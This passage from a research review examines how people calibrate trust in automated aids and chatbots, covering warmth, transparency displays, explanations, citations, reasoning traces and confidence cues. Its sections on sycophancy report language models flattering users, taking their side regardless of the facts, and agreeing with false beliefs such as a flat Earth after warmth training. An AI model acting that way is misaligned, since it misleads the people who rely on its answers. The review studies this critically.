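Guyton suggests that neutral or slightly rude feedback might help overconfident new users. This would make sense only with an accurate aid, since the extra reliance may not be justified if the aid is wrong 40% of the time. The feedback would also increase users' workload.

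### Warm chatbots

A chatbot usually responds only when someone writes to it, so timing matters less than tone. In *The Decision to Verify* (Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne, 2026), 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a chatbot that was right on three of them. They could also search the web. For half the participants, the chatbot's initial answers opened with "Amazing question!" and included emojis and a friendly offer to discuss the topic further. The other half saw the same answers in a neutral style.

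The warm style roughly doubled the odds that people would agree with the chatbot's wrong answers (p = 0.030), which is the result Yazan and colleagues emphasise. The estimated effect on agreement with correct answers was nearly as large (p = 0.057), so warmth seems to have made people more willing to accept any answer, rather than worse at telling right from wrong. Because the chatbot was right half the time, the benefits and harms should roughly cancel out, and warmth had no significant effect on people's overall accuracy. It also didn't detectably change how often they checked the answers elsewhere.

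The same researchers found no such effect in a larger experiment, *Personalized to Persuade* (2026). They asked 407 people whether a fictional city should set aside money for the risks of a flood barrier, as experts recommended. An AI assistant then argued that the experts had exaggerated the risks. Of the people who had initially supported setting the money aside, between 54% and 60% changed their minds, depending on the version of the assistant. Greetings, praise and emojis had no detectable effect on these decisions or on trust.

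Warmth alone made the assistant less persuasive. People's confidence in the experts fell about seven points less, on a 100-point scale, than it did without warmth. This effect disappeared when the assistant also tailored its explanations to the person's job or hobbies. Yazan and colleagues suggest that praise may have looked like an attempt to persuade, or that emojis made the assistant seem less competent. The budget question had no correct answer, so the experiment can't show whether anyone's judgement improved.

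The neutral versions in both experiments already scored above the midpoint for warmth, so extra friendliness may have added little. The stakes also differed between the experiments. People answering factual questions earned a small bonus for each correct answer, while those deciding about an imaginary flood barrier had nothing to gain or lose.

### Flattery and agreement

Language models tend to flatter their users or agree with them even at the expense of the truth, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Sun and Wang (2025), in *Be Friendly, Not Friends*, tested flattery and agreement separately. They had 224 people discuss driverless cars with a chatbot. Its tone was either complimentary or neutral, and it either adopted the user's opinion or kept presenting both sides.

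People found a complimentary chatbot less authentic when it adopted their opinion (3.55 out of 7) than when it stayed balanced (4.03), but they found a neutral-toned chatbot more authentic when it agreed with them (4.09) than when it stayed balanced (3.71). Perceived authenticity was linked to trust. Obvious flattery may therefore make users wary, while agreement in a sober tone can seem like an honest opinion. The evidence is modest, because the interaction between tone and agreement was only just significant (p = 0.033) and people barely noticed the difference in tone, rating the complimentary chatbot 4.97 for warmth and praise and the neutral one 4.81.

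*Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) provides stronger evidence about agreement. In one experiment, 804 people read about a personal conflict and imagined being the person whom users of an online forum had judged to be in the wrong. They then read an AI response that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In another, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot that either tended to take their side or did not.

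In both experiments, people who received the sycophantic responses were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or otherwise repair the relationship. In the live conversations, their belief that they were right was about one point higher on a seven-point scale. They also rated the responses as better and trusted the AI model more.

If the forum's judgement was sound, people in the first experiment trusted the model that gave worse advice more. A forum vote is an imperfect standard, and the live conversations had no independent verdict. Still, a model that takes the user's side regardless of the facts does not seem to deserve more trust for doing so. Cheng and colleagues also varied whether the written responses sounded human or machine-like, and report that the effects held across both styles.

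### When warmth changes accuracy

An experimenter can make an answer warmer without changing its content, but developers often train a model to be warm, which can also change what it tells people. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, rewrote replies from real chatbot conversations to be warmer while trying to keep the content the same. They then trained five language models on these replies and tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, conspiracy theories and medicine.

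The warm models' error rate was on average 7.4 percentage points higher than the original models'. The gap was 11 points when the user stated a false belief and 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. In one example, a user who is feeling down says that the Earth is flat, and the warm model agrees. Yet all but one of the warm models, a small one, did about as well as the originals on standard tests of broad knowledge and mathematics, so a developer who relied on those tests could miss the problem.

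Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that models learn this pattern from human writing, in which people who want to seem warm often avoid contradicting others. To check whether any extra training would have increased errors, they trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold, direct style. The cold models' error rates ranged from 3 percentage points above the originals' to 13 points below. An earlier version of the paper, *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (2025), reports that instructing two models to be warm, rather than training them, also increased errors, but less consistently.

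*Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (2026) disputes how much of the damage comes from warmth. It compared models trained on the same data with and without warm rewriting, and attributes much of the damage to the data, which differed from what the models had learned from before. The cold models seem to be evidence against this, since they were trained on the same conversations as the warm ones. But a direct style might itself prevent some errors and so hide damage done by the data. The paper also found that rewarding a model for empathy weakened its recall of facts, so some trade-off remains.

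The effect also varies between models. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) gave 13 fairly small models agreeable personas, which made some more sycophantic but had no effect or the opposite effect on others. *FIGS* (2026) tested eight newer models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1. An instruction to put accuracy first made all eight less sycophantic, but most then failed more often to give users warranted validation.

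If warmth does lower accuracy, a friendly tone is weak evidence that a model is less reliable, so people who trust it more because of its tone are adjusting their trust in the wrong direction. Suppose a model is right 80% of the time and warmth has the same effect as feature A in the earlier invented example, which made users accept more answers whether they were right or wrong. Out of every 100 answers, users will accept 12 wrong ones instead of 8. If training for warmth also lowers the model's accuracy to 73%, they will accept 16 wrong ones. They will also accept 62 correct answers instead of the original 56, so whether they are better off depends on how much harm the wrong ones do.

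### Calling a system trustworthy

The phrase "trustworthy AI" has become common among developers and regulators. Dorsch and Deroy (2025), in *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable*, tested whether the label affects people's opinions. They gave 478 people a short definition of either "trustworthy AI" or "reliable AI", followed by three stories about AI systems that help drivers plan, park or steer. The stories were identical except for the label and related words.

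The label made no significant difference to how much people blamed the AI, how confident they felt about driving with it, how competent they thought it was or whether they intended to use it. People who read about "trustworthy" AI agreed more that such systems care about our well-being (p = 0.003) and would be easy to learn to use (p = 0.048). The second result could well be chance, since Dorsch and Deroy tested eight such statements. The result for well-being is statistically stronger, but participants had just read a definition of trustworthy AI which said that it should care about ethical norms, and they may have been repeating that.

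## Displays that show operators how automation works

Operators who supervise drones, aircraft systems or automated cars often need a display of the system's aims and calculations. Such a display gives them something to check, unlike a claim that the system is trustworthy. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) sums up pilots' confusion about flight management computers in three questions: what the computer is doing, why it did something, and what it will do next.

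### Three levels of transparency

In 2014, Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory published the situation awareness-based agent transparency model, which sorts the information a display can give operators about automation into three levels. Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to follow. Level 1 covers the system's goals and proposed actions, Level 2 covers its reasoning, and Level 3 covers the results it expects if the operator follows its advice, including how uncertain those results are.

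Suppose an operator has to send one of two drones to look for a missing boat. In clear weather drone A would arrive in 20 minutes and drone B in 26, but the map shows a storm on A's route that will add 14 minutes. The automation has added only 4 minutes for the storm, so it wrongly recommends A. The table shows the automation's display as each level is added.

| Level | What the display adds | What the operator can check |
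|---|---|---|
| 1 | Send drone A. Goal: earliest arrival. | Whether this is the right goal |
| 2 | In clear weather, A takes 20 minutes and B takes 26. | Whether A is really the faster drone |
| 3 | The storm will delay A by 4 minutes. Expected arrival: A in 24 minutes, B in 26, give or take 2. | Whether the delay matches the map |

With Level 1 alone, the operator has to work out both arrival times to find the mistake. Level 2 adds a true fact that happens to support the wrong recommendation, so it may only make the operator more confident in that recommendation. Level 3 shows the mistake on the screen, but the operator still has to compare it with the map.

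Researchers differ on where Level 2 ends and Level 3 begins, so it is safer to judge a display by what it showed than by the level its designers gave it.

### Choosing an uncrewed vehicle

*Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023) reports the best test of how transparency and reliability combine. The 193 participants each completed 120 simulated missions. In each mission, an aid called the Recommender compared two uncrewed vehicles and recommended one, based on travel time, fuel use and how easily others could detect them, allowing for hazards such as thunderstorms. Participants had a minute to accept its choice or pick the other vehicle. They also judged whether its information was accurate, and they learned the right answers after each mission.

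One display showed the Recommender's final scores and which vehicle it rated better on each count (Levels 1 and 2). The fuller display also showed the hazards factored into the score and how much each one changed it (Level 3). The Recommender was reliable on 65% of missions for half the participants and 90% for the rest. A mission counted as unreliable if the information contained any error, even when the recommended vehicle was correct.

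| Measure | Basic or fuller display | 65% or 90% reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 88% or 94% | 88% or 93% |
| Correct rejection | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Time per correct decision | 18.0 or 13.5 seconds | 17.2 or 14.3 seconds |
| Workload (0 to 100) | 57.6 or 53.0 | No significant difference |
| Trust (1 to 5) | No significant difference | 2.30 or 3.14 |
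| Usability (0 to 100) | 60.3 or 64.8 | 56.3 or 68.7 |

The fuller display made people faster and more accurate without making them trust the Recommender more. Reliability affected usability ratings more than the display did, even though it didn't change the layout. People seem to find a system easier to use when it is right more often, which is another reason not to treat usability scores as a measure of the interface alone.

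With the basic display, correct acceptance was lower when the Recommender was less reliable, but with the fuller display it was about the same at both levels of reliability. Gegoff and colleagues conclude that transparency stopped people from rejecting good advice from a mediocre system. But an acceptance counted as correct only if the participant also judged the information correctly. Someone who chose the right vehicle but overlooked a harmless miscalculation was marked wrong, and such miscalculations are harder to spot when the display leaves out the calculation. Part of the improvement may have come from participants noticing more harmless errors.

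The fuller display did not help people catch the reliable Recommender's wrong recommendations. They rejected 65% of them with the fuller display and 67% with the basic one. When the Recommender was less reliable, people using the fuller display rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people check a system less closely once it has a good record, but they did not track where participants looked. The rates are also imprecise, because the reliable Recommender was wrong on at most 12 missions.

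### Better discrimination and more agreement

*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) measured discrimination directly with a similar task. The 131 students completed 100 missions with a Level 1 display and another 100 with a display that had all three levels. The Recommender chose the right vehicle 75% of the time.

| Measure | Level 1 display | All three levels |
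|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Discrimination (d′) | 1.81 | 2.15 |
| Acceptance threshold (c) | −0.25 | −0.39 |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 2.41 | 2.60 |

People got better at telling right advice from wrong (d′ rose), but they also became more willing to accept advice in general, so they rejected hardly any more of the wrong advice. If their threshold for accepting advice had stayed at −0.25, the rise in d′ would have increased the share of wrong advice they rejected by about five percentage points.

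Whether this extra readiness was a mistake depends on how harmful each kind of error is. If both are equally harmful, the best threshold for an aid that is right 75% of the time is about −0.5 at the higher d′, so participants were still a little too cautious and the fuller display moved them in the right direction. If accepting a wrong recommendation does three times as much harm as rejecting a correct one, the best threshold is zero, and the fuller display moved them away from it.

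The acceptance and rejection rates imply that participants chose the right vehicle on about 82.5% of missions with the Level 1 display and 86.5% with the fuller one. In 20 practice missions without any aid, they had chosen correctly 83% of the time. They were still learning then, but the comparison suggests that a recommendation alone from a 75% reliable aid helped them very little.

In both conditions, the screen showed all the facts needed to choose a vehicle. The fuller display also showed the Recommender's arithmetic, so people could check a sum instead of working it out themselves, and some of the added trust may simply reflect this help.

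Fuller displays do not always help people tell correct advice from incorrect advice. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency* (Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues, 2025), the first experiment switched 73 people between sparse and full displays from one mission to the next. The full display raised acceptance of correct advice from 88% to 92% and made people more willing to accept advice in general, moving their threshold from −0.30 to −0.48. It had no significant effect on d′, which measures how well they distinguished correct advice from incorrect advice.

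In a second experiment, 88 people used each display for 50 missions in a row. In the last block, those using the full display discriminated better than those using the sparse one, but there was no such difference in the first block. Operators may need steady practice with a detailed display before they know where to look for mistakes.

Tatasciore and colleagues then pooled six of their group's experiments. On average, fuller displays improved discrimination, sped up decisions, lowered workload and raised trust. Discrimination improved because participants accepted more correct advice, but their rejection of wrong advice did not reliably improve. Pooling makes these averages more precise, but all six experiments used much the same task, so they are weak evidence about other kinds of work.

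### Reasons for an emergency landing

In a small study of experts by Ho and colleagues, 12 commercial pilots compared airports suggested by NASA's Emergency Landing Planner, software that picks a route and runway when a flight has to divert. The pilots always saw the weather, runway details and route. In one condition they also saw the planner's estimate of the chance of landing on the first attempt. In another they saw this estimate and the reasons for it, such as a crosswind too strong for a safe landing.

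Pilots trusted the planner more when it displayed reasons than when it displayed neither reasons nor an estimate. All 12 preferred the version with reasons, and one said it helped him catch something he would otherwise have missed. But the pilots did not rate this version as significantly more transparent. Ho and colleagues think they asked about transparency too early, before the pilots had seen all three versions.

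In half the scenarios, the pilots had important information that the planner lacked, such as that a passenger was seriously ill. The planner's top-ranked airport might then be a poor choice, so pilots should have been less inclined to agree with it. Ho and colleagues measured agreement as the correlation between the pilots' and the planner's rankings of the airports, where 1 means an identical order and 0 means no relationship.

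| What the pilots saw | Planner had the same information | Planner lacked information |
|---|---|---|
| Basic facts only | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Estimated chance of landing | 0.78 | 0.16 |
| Estimate and reasons | 0.75 | 0.42 |

The estimate alone brought pilots closer to the planner only when the planner had all the information. Adding reasons seemed to bring them closer even when the planner lacked some information, and Ho and colleagues suspect that the reasons were too convincing. The study had only 12 pilots, and the changes across the rows were not statistically significant in either column, so it suggests a possible risk but does not establish one.

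The warning is plausible because the displayed reasons could all be correct. A pilot who checked the planner's crosswind information would find no error, and nothing on the screen would show that the calculation had left out the nearest hospital. Displayed reasons make a calculation error much easier to spot than a missing fact. Some pilots asked for a way to enter their reason for diverting, which would let them supply the missing information.

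Lyons, Sadler and colleagues gave a version of the task to 13 commercial pilots who had to land several aircraft at once. These pilots also trusted the planner most when it showed its reasons, which supports the earlier result. But they could have chosen better or worse airports when they trusted it more.

### Explaining limits in advance

Designers can also explain a system before anyone uses it. Researchers at Ulm University in Germany tried this in 2019 with 47 people in a simulated automated car. They told half of them that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a lorry, could disrupt the sensors and that the car would then pull over and stop. These participants also experienced such a failure during practice. The other half heard only that the car had a safe mode.

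Hearing about the car's weaknesses did not significantly reduce trust at the start. During the main drive, the car failed once for some participants in both groups. Among those who had heard little, average trust fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale, then returned to 5.55 by the next measurement. Among those who knew about the glare, it barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67 and then 5.83.

The explanation probably mattered more than the practice. In the team's first experiment, everyone experienced a failure during practice without hearing the cause, and trust still dropped from 5.69 to 5.06 when the car failed again. But this inference relies on comparing two separate experiments. In the second experiment, the groups whose cars failed had only 11 and 12 members, and the researchers tested each group's drop in trust separately instead of testing whether the drops differed.

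It is reasonable for a driver to keep trusting the car after one failure of a kind they already expected. It would be less reasonable if the failures continued, because a driver who can explain them might excuse too many. The car failed only once in the study, and the researchers measured trust by questionnaire, so the results don't show whether informed drivers were any better at judging when to take over.

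Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025), in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, tested the effect of explaining an aid to students in advance. The aid advised them which way to steer to avoid another ship. In an earlier version of the task, students followed 89% of its advice to turn right, which fits the maritime rule of passing behind the other ship, but only 63% of its advice to turn left. The aid was correct 87% of the time, and refusing its advice brought the ships closer together. In the new version, the aid took the rule into account, and the instructions explained this. Students then followed the aid more often and steered more safely. However, the aid's method changed along with the explanation, so students may have followed it more because its advice fitted the rule better.

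### Why reviews disagree

Pharmer and colleagues summarize a meta-analysis by Sargent and colleagues in which transparency had a large positive effect on accuracy and a medium one on speed. Transparency also made people depend more on the automation. By contrast, Rajabiyazdi pooled ten studies in *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

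The two analyses may have covered quite different designs. Sargent and colleagues counted raw data, instructions about a system's method and ratings of its confidence as forms of transparency, and there is little reason to expect these to work equally well. Overall accuracy is also a poor measure of how well people judge an aid's advice, since it can rise just because they accept more advice from a good aid.

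The experiments on uncrewed vehicles suggest, more narrowly, that transparency improves discrimination when a system's mistakes are visible in the steps on the screen and the operator has independent facts to check those steps against. Even these conditions do not guarantee an improvement. Tatasciore and colleagues cite an experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, also on uncrewed vehicles, in which a more transparent display made discrimination worse.

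### Time and attention

A display can show more information without slowing people down. In the experiment by Gegoff and colleagues, participants made correct decisions 4.5 seconds faster with the fuller display, probably because it used bars and symbols where many earlier displays had used text. They first had 20 minutes of training on the task, though, and another 20 on the Recommender.

People often decline extra detail about how automation works when given the choice. Both experiments in *Adaptable Automation Transparency* included missions in which participants could choose whether to see the full display. On average, they chose it on 41% of these missions, even though it took no time to load and added little clutter. In the second experiment, 24% of participants never opened it and 14% always did.

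People in the first experiment tended to choose the full display for missions they expected to be hard, but they were no more likely to choose it when a mistake would cost them more of their bonus. Being able to choose did not improve their decisions compared with a fixed display, and in the first experiment it increased their workload.

Fuller displays may help busy operators less than these figures suggest. Tatasciore and colleagues note that in earlier work such displays did not offset the harm from high time pressure or a second task, and people who supervise real vehicles often face both.

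## Explanations, sources and visible reasoning in AI answers

The students who chose between uncrewed vehicles had training and could see the facts they needed on the same screen. Someone who asks a chatbot a question often has only the answer and any support the chatbot adds, such as an explanation, links to sources or a record of its reasoning.

An explanation can help people tell right answers from wrong ones if it exposes an error they can check. In an example from *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025), a chatbot answered that more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil, but its explanation put Brazil's population at about 213 million and the continent's at about 430 million. A reader who divides one number by the other gets about half, and can reject the answer without knowing anything else about South America.

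An explanation can also persuade people without helping them check the answer. They may take its presence, length or technical vocabulary as a sign that the system is competent. These features can't improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones (d′) if wrong answers come with equally long and technical explanations.

Language models make this more likely because they can write a fluent justification for a wrong answer as easily as for a right one. The justification may not describe how the model reached the answer. Kim and colleagues asked 16 people to think aloud while they used ChatGPT, and nine treated its explanations as at least somewhat faithful accounts of how it had reached its answers. Three others, who all knew a lot about language models, strongly disagreed.

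### Explanations with no content

One way to separate the two effects is to give people explanations that contain no information. If these raise trust as much as real ones do, the content can't be the reason. Malin Eiband and colleagues tried this in 2019, before chatbots were common, and called such explanations "placebic". They took the idea from a finding in social psychology that people were more willing to grant a request that came with a reason, even an empty one.

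Thirty people in a laboratory used a prototype app that gave nutrition advice. One group got no explanations, another got real ones and a third got placebic ones. A placebic explanation might be that the app recommended a meal because its algorithm had selected it. People reported similar levels of trust with placebic and real explanations.

The study had so few participants that it could easily have missed a moderate difference between the groups, and it measured what people reported rather than whether they followed bad advice. The results suggest that the mere presence of an explanation accounts for some of the trust people place in it, but they don't suggest that its content never matters.

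### Explanations and links from a chatbot

Kim and colleagues tested explanations from language models in a larger experiment. They gave 308 American adults eight factual questions, each with two possible answers and a response from an invented chatbot called Theta. Half of Theta's answers were wrong. Its answers came with an explanation, links to three real and mostly accurate web pages, both, or neither. The table gives the share of answers that people accepted, and the d′ and c calculated from these shares.

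| What came with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 | −0.61 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 | −0.86 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 | −0.55 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 | −0.79 |

The negative d′ values mean that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. Kim and colleagues had chosen questions that most people got wrong in a pilot test, so the wrong answers tended to sound more plausible.

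Explanations mainly made people more likely to accept Theta's answers, whether right or wrong. There was a slight rise in d′, which measures how well people tell right answers from wrong ones, but this is not good evidence of better judgement because the effects on right and wrong answers did not differ significantly. People given links judged answers better, accepting more of the right ones and fewer of the wrong ones.

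Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves, as the one about Brazil did. People accepted 69.7% of the wrong answers with these explanations, compared with 83.3% when the explanation was consistent. An explanation can therefore expose an error, but people usually accepted the answer even when its explanation disproved it. The comparison rests on only three questions, which may have differed from the rest in other ways.

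Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a link, and people clicked on only about a quarter of the occasions when they could. When they clicked, they spent 2.11 minutes on the question, compared with 1.08 when they didn't, and rejected 37.0% of wrong answers, compared with 24.2%. The links may not explain all of this difference, because people who click may be more careful anyway. Everyone received the same payment however many questions they got right, so they had little reason to spend the extra minute.

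### Random citations

If few people open links, a chatbot can gain trust from links that don't support its answers. Ding, Facciani and colleagues tested this in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers* (2025). They had 303 people each ask a chatbot ten questions of their own and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came with zero, one or five citations, depending on the group. Some people saw citations to pages that a web search had found for that answer. For others, the researchers picked citations at random from those for other participants' questions.

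Average trust was 7.73 without citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, but the difference between one and five was not significant. After adjusting for people's backgrounds, Ding and colleagues estimated that citations raised trust by 0.39 points and that making the citations random lowered it by 0.27.

Answers with random citations scored about 0.13 points higher than answers with none. Ding and colleagues conclude that even random citations raise trust, but the two estimates behind this difference each have a standard error of about 0.09, so the gain could be chance. The penalty for completely irrelevant citations is more informative, at only about a quarter of a point on a ten-point scale.

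People could see a citation's web address by hovering over its number. They did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers that had citations, or about 10%, and tended to trust those answers less. When people checked random citations, their average trust was 7.55, not significantly different from the 7.73 for answers without citations.

Checking seems to have removed trust that the citations didn't justify. But people chose which answers to check, and they may have checked the ones they already doubted. Ding and colleagues' own theory favours this reading. It draws on the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means no longer monitoring them, which implies that distrust leads to checking. People also seem to have learned little from what they found, because their trust in later answers didn't fall noticeably after they had checked a random citation.

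Participants could ask anything they liked, so the experiment can't show whether the answers deserved the trust they got. *Trust Me on This* (2026) instead showed people pairs of answers, one objectively better than the other, from systems that retrieve documents before responding. It reports that people's trust did not always match the quality of the answers.

A citation is a cheap signal, and it becomes informative when someone follows it.

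### Tools that do some of the checking

Designers can save users work by checking the sources for them. Zhang and colleagues showed 81 participants a panel of supported claims. With the panel, true summaries scored 4.15 points higher than false ones. With a banner that only disclosed the use of AI, the difference was 1.66 points.

That panel was always right, but in practice people who rely on such a panel can only spot errors as well as it does. The automatic version splits an answer into claims, searches the web for each one and gives more weight to reputable sources that match the claim closely. It also generates five answers to the same question and lowers the score if they contradict each other.

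In the test on 200 AI answers, the amount of supporting evidence ranked sound answers above fabricated ones 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. Zhang and colleagues point out that a web search can find plenty of support for a popular misconception. The check for contradictions reached 60%, but the combined score reached only about 54%. Someone who simply believed a panel with that accuracy would have a d′ of about 0.1.

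Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared three ways to help people check facts that an AI system had extracted from three news articles about threatened species, such as where a study took place and what it found. The 162 participants judged whether each fact was correct, and 30% of the facts were wrong. One group had the full article, another had the three most relevant paragraphs, and the third had an explanation written by an AI system.

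| Help with checking | Time per correct judgement | Overall accuracy | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Trust in the AI's answers (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 seconds | 85.7% | 91% | 26% | 4.1 |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 seconds | 83.1% | 84% | 19% | 4.3 |
| AI explanation | 25.4 seconds | 80.8% | 98% | 60% | 5.4 |

The two acceptance rates are estimates based on overall accuracy, overall acceptance and the 30% share of wrong answers. Overall accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups, but they made different mistakes. Out of 100 answers, people with the three paragraphs would miss about 6 errors and wrongly reject about 11 correct answers, while people with the AI explanation would miss about 18 errors and wrongly reject about one correct answer. The d′ values are all close to 2, so the explanation mainly made people much more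 willing to accept answers.

The design probably exaggerated this effect. Irons and colleagues told participants that a different AI would check each answer and explain why it thought the answer was right or wrong. They had actually instructed that AI to justify the answer, although it sometimes pointed out the error anyway. Participants who believed the instructions had good reason to accept an answer that seemed to have passed a second check. An AI that really looked for errors might have helped them more.

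For answers that summarised or combined several points, people were most accurate with the full article, though the difference between the full article and the three paragraphs was not significant. A short extract can leave out the sentence that shows an answer is wrong.

### Visible reasoning

Many recent language models write out a long series of intermediate steps, called a reasoning trace, before they answer. Some products show users the whole trace and others show a summary. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* cites research in which the correctness of a trace was only loosely related to the correctness of the answer, even though the trace looks like a record of how the model reached that answer.

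In that experiment, high-school graduates judged AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from a difficult Indian engineering entrance exam. The researchers wanted people who could follow an explanation but couldn't easily solve the problems themselves. Each of the five groups had 25 people.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
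|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Arguments for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

In the paper's figures, people who saw the full reasoning trace accepted more right answers and no more wrong ones. Their d′, which measures how well they told right answers from wrong ones, was about as high as that of people who saw arguments on both sides. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that reasoning traces make people accept more answers whether or not they are right, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell the difference. People who saw arguments on both sides did accept wrong answers least often, which matters most when such mistakes are serious.

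Both results are uncertain because each group judged only about 100 wrong answers. With so few, a rate near 50% could easily be off by ten percentage points, and the rates for wrong answers ranged only from 47% to 58%.

When people found a trace useful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, they judged 87% of the answers to be correct, compared with 36% when they didn't. If models write more confused traces when they get a problem wrong, a confused trace could help people spot wrong answers. But people's judgements were right 67% of the time when they found the trace unhelpful and only 56% of the time when they found it helpful, so a clear trace seems to have given them too much confidence.

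People most often found the one-sided arguments useful in this way, at 83%, compared with 57% for traces. But a different model wrote those arguments after the first model had answered, so they couldn't have shown how the first model reached its answer.

Even a clear and accurate trace can't show what the model never considered, such as the personality information the AI system lacked in the experiment described at the start.

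### Showing a model's traits and limits

Some designers try to inform users about the model itself instead of a particular answer. In *Neural Transparency*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2025) used activity inside a chatbot's neural network to chart its likely personality, including traits such as empathy, toxicity and sycophancy. For each trait, they compared the network's activity under opposite instructions, such as to be empathetic or detached. They then measured how far a user's own instructions pushed the activity in either direction.

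Eighty people wrote instructions for a chatbot that would provide emotional support, and about half of them saw the chart before chatting with it. Afterwards, those who had seen the chart rated their trust in the chatbot at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). They were no more confident that they could predict its unintended behaviour, revised their instructions about as often, and ended up with similar chatbots. Yet they rated the chart 5.98 out of 7 for helpfulness and were keen to use it again.

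The chart's effect on trust is doubtful. People in the chart group already reported slightly more trust before they saw the chart, and their trust did not change significantly more than the other group's. Karny and colleagues asked people to predict the chatbot's traits only before the chart appeared, so they could not test whether the chart made predictions more accurate.

Telling people about a system's weaknesses gives them a reason for caution, but it doesn't necessarily lower their trust. In the skin-lesion study by Ventura and colleagues, trust in individual predictions averaged 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1 among people warned about distorted photographs, and 0.67 among people who had seen no example predictions.

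The warning may not have caused the extra trust either. The warned group had also seen examples of a confident and an unconfident prediction, and people who saw such examples without the warning did not differ significantly from them. How well trust matched the system's performance differed significantly between the warned group and the group without examples on three of six measures of performance. People did not become better calibrated over the 15 cases. A general warning about blurred photographs can help with a particular prediction only if the user can see that the photograph is blurred.

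### The cost of checking

Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld argue in *In Search of Verifiability* that an explanation helps users make a decision only to the extent that it lets them verify the AI's answer. Whether they will verify it depends largely on how much work that takes compared with solving the task themselves.

Suppose a task takes T minutes unaided, checking the AI's answer takes V minutes, and the AI is right in a share R of cases. A user who checks every answer and redoes the wrong ones spends on average V + (1 − R) × T minutes per task. This saves time only if V is less than R × T. For a ten-minute task and an AI that is right 80% of the time, checking must take less than eight minutes. If the AI is right only half the time, checking must take less than five. This assumes that a check always catches an error, so an imperfect check is worth less.

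The explanation about Brazil easily meets this condition, because a reader can do one division instead of looking up two populations. The three paragraphs in the experiment by Irons and colleagues also cut checking time by more than a quarter without significantly reducing accuracy. A physics derivation may fail the condition, because finding a mistake in it can take much of the knowledge needed to solve the problem.

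Explanations add little for people who already know the answer, since they can check the AI with very little effort. In the entrance-exam experiment, people who said they knew the answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time with no explanation, and no type of explanation improved on that. People who thought they could solve the problem with more time judged it correctly 47% of the time when they saw only the AI's answer and 64% when they also saw arguments on both sides. These subgroups are small, but the pattern makes sense if the arguments showed people where to look for a mistake.

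A shorter checking time is evidence that an aid makes checking easier only if people still catch the errors. In the experiment by Irons and colleagues, people were fastest with AI explanations, at 25 seconds, but they accepted about 60% of the wrong answers. They had read an argument for the answer and had no article to compare it with.

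## Displays of confidence and uncertainty

A confidence display shows how likely a system's current output is to be correct. It may be a percentage, a warning symbol or a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but". Unlike a polished screen, it can change from one answer to the next, showing people which ones to doubt. The doubtful-sounding voice in the periscope experiment by Carter and colleagues was one such display.

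Such a display improves people's judgement only if the stated confidence tracks correctness and people act on it.

Confidence figures help users choose between answers only if they are higher for right answers than for wrong ones. If an aid is right 80% of the time and shows "80% sure" beside every answer, the figure is accurate but doesn't help users choose. An aid that shows 99% for its good answers and 90% for its doubtful ones exaggerates both, but a user who knows this can still learn something from the difference.

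### A worked example

Suppose an aid is right 80% of the time overall and labels each answer "sure" or "unsure". It is right in 95% of the "sure" cases and 50% of the "unsure" ones. If s is the share of "sure" cases, then:

0.95 × s + 0.50 × (1 − s) = 0.80

This gives s = 0.30/0.45, or two thirds. Out of 300 answers, the aid labels 200 "sure", of which 190 are right, and 100 "unsure", of which 50 are right.

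Now suppose that a user working alone would be right 70% of the time, whichever label the aid chose.

| How the user relies on the aid | Right answers out of 300 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores it | 210 | 70% |
| Accepts 200 answers at random | 230 | 77% |
| Accepts everything | 240 | 80% |
| Accepts only the 200 "sure" answers | 260 | 87% |

Someone who accepts only the 200 "sure" answers relies on the aid as often as someone who accepts 200 at random, but gets 30 more right. The first person accepts 79% of the aid's correct answers and 17% of its wrong ones, which gives a d′ of about 1.8, compared with zero for accepting at random.

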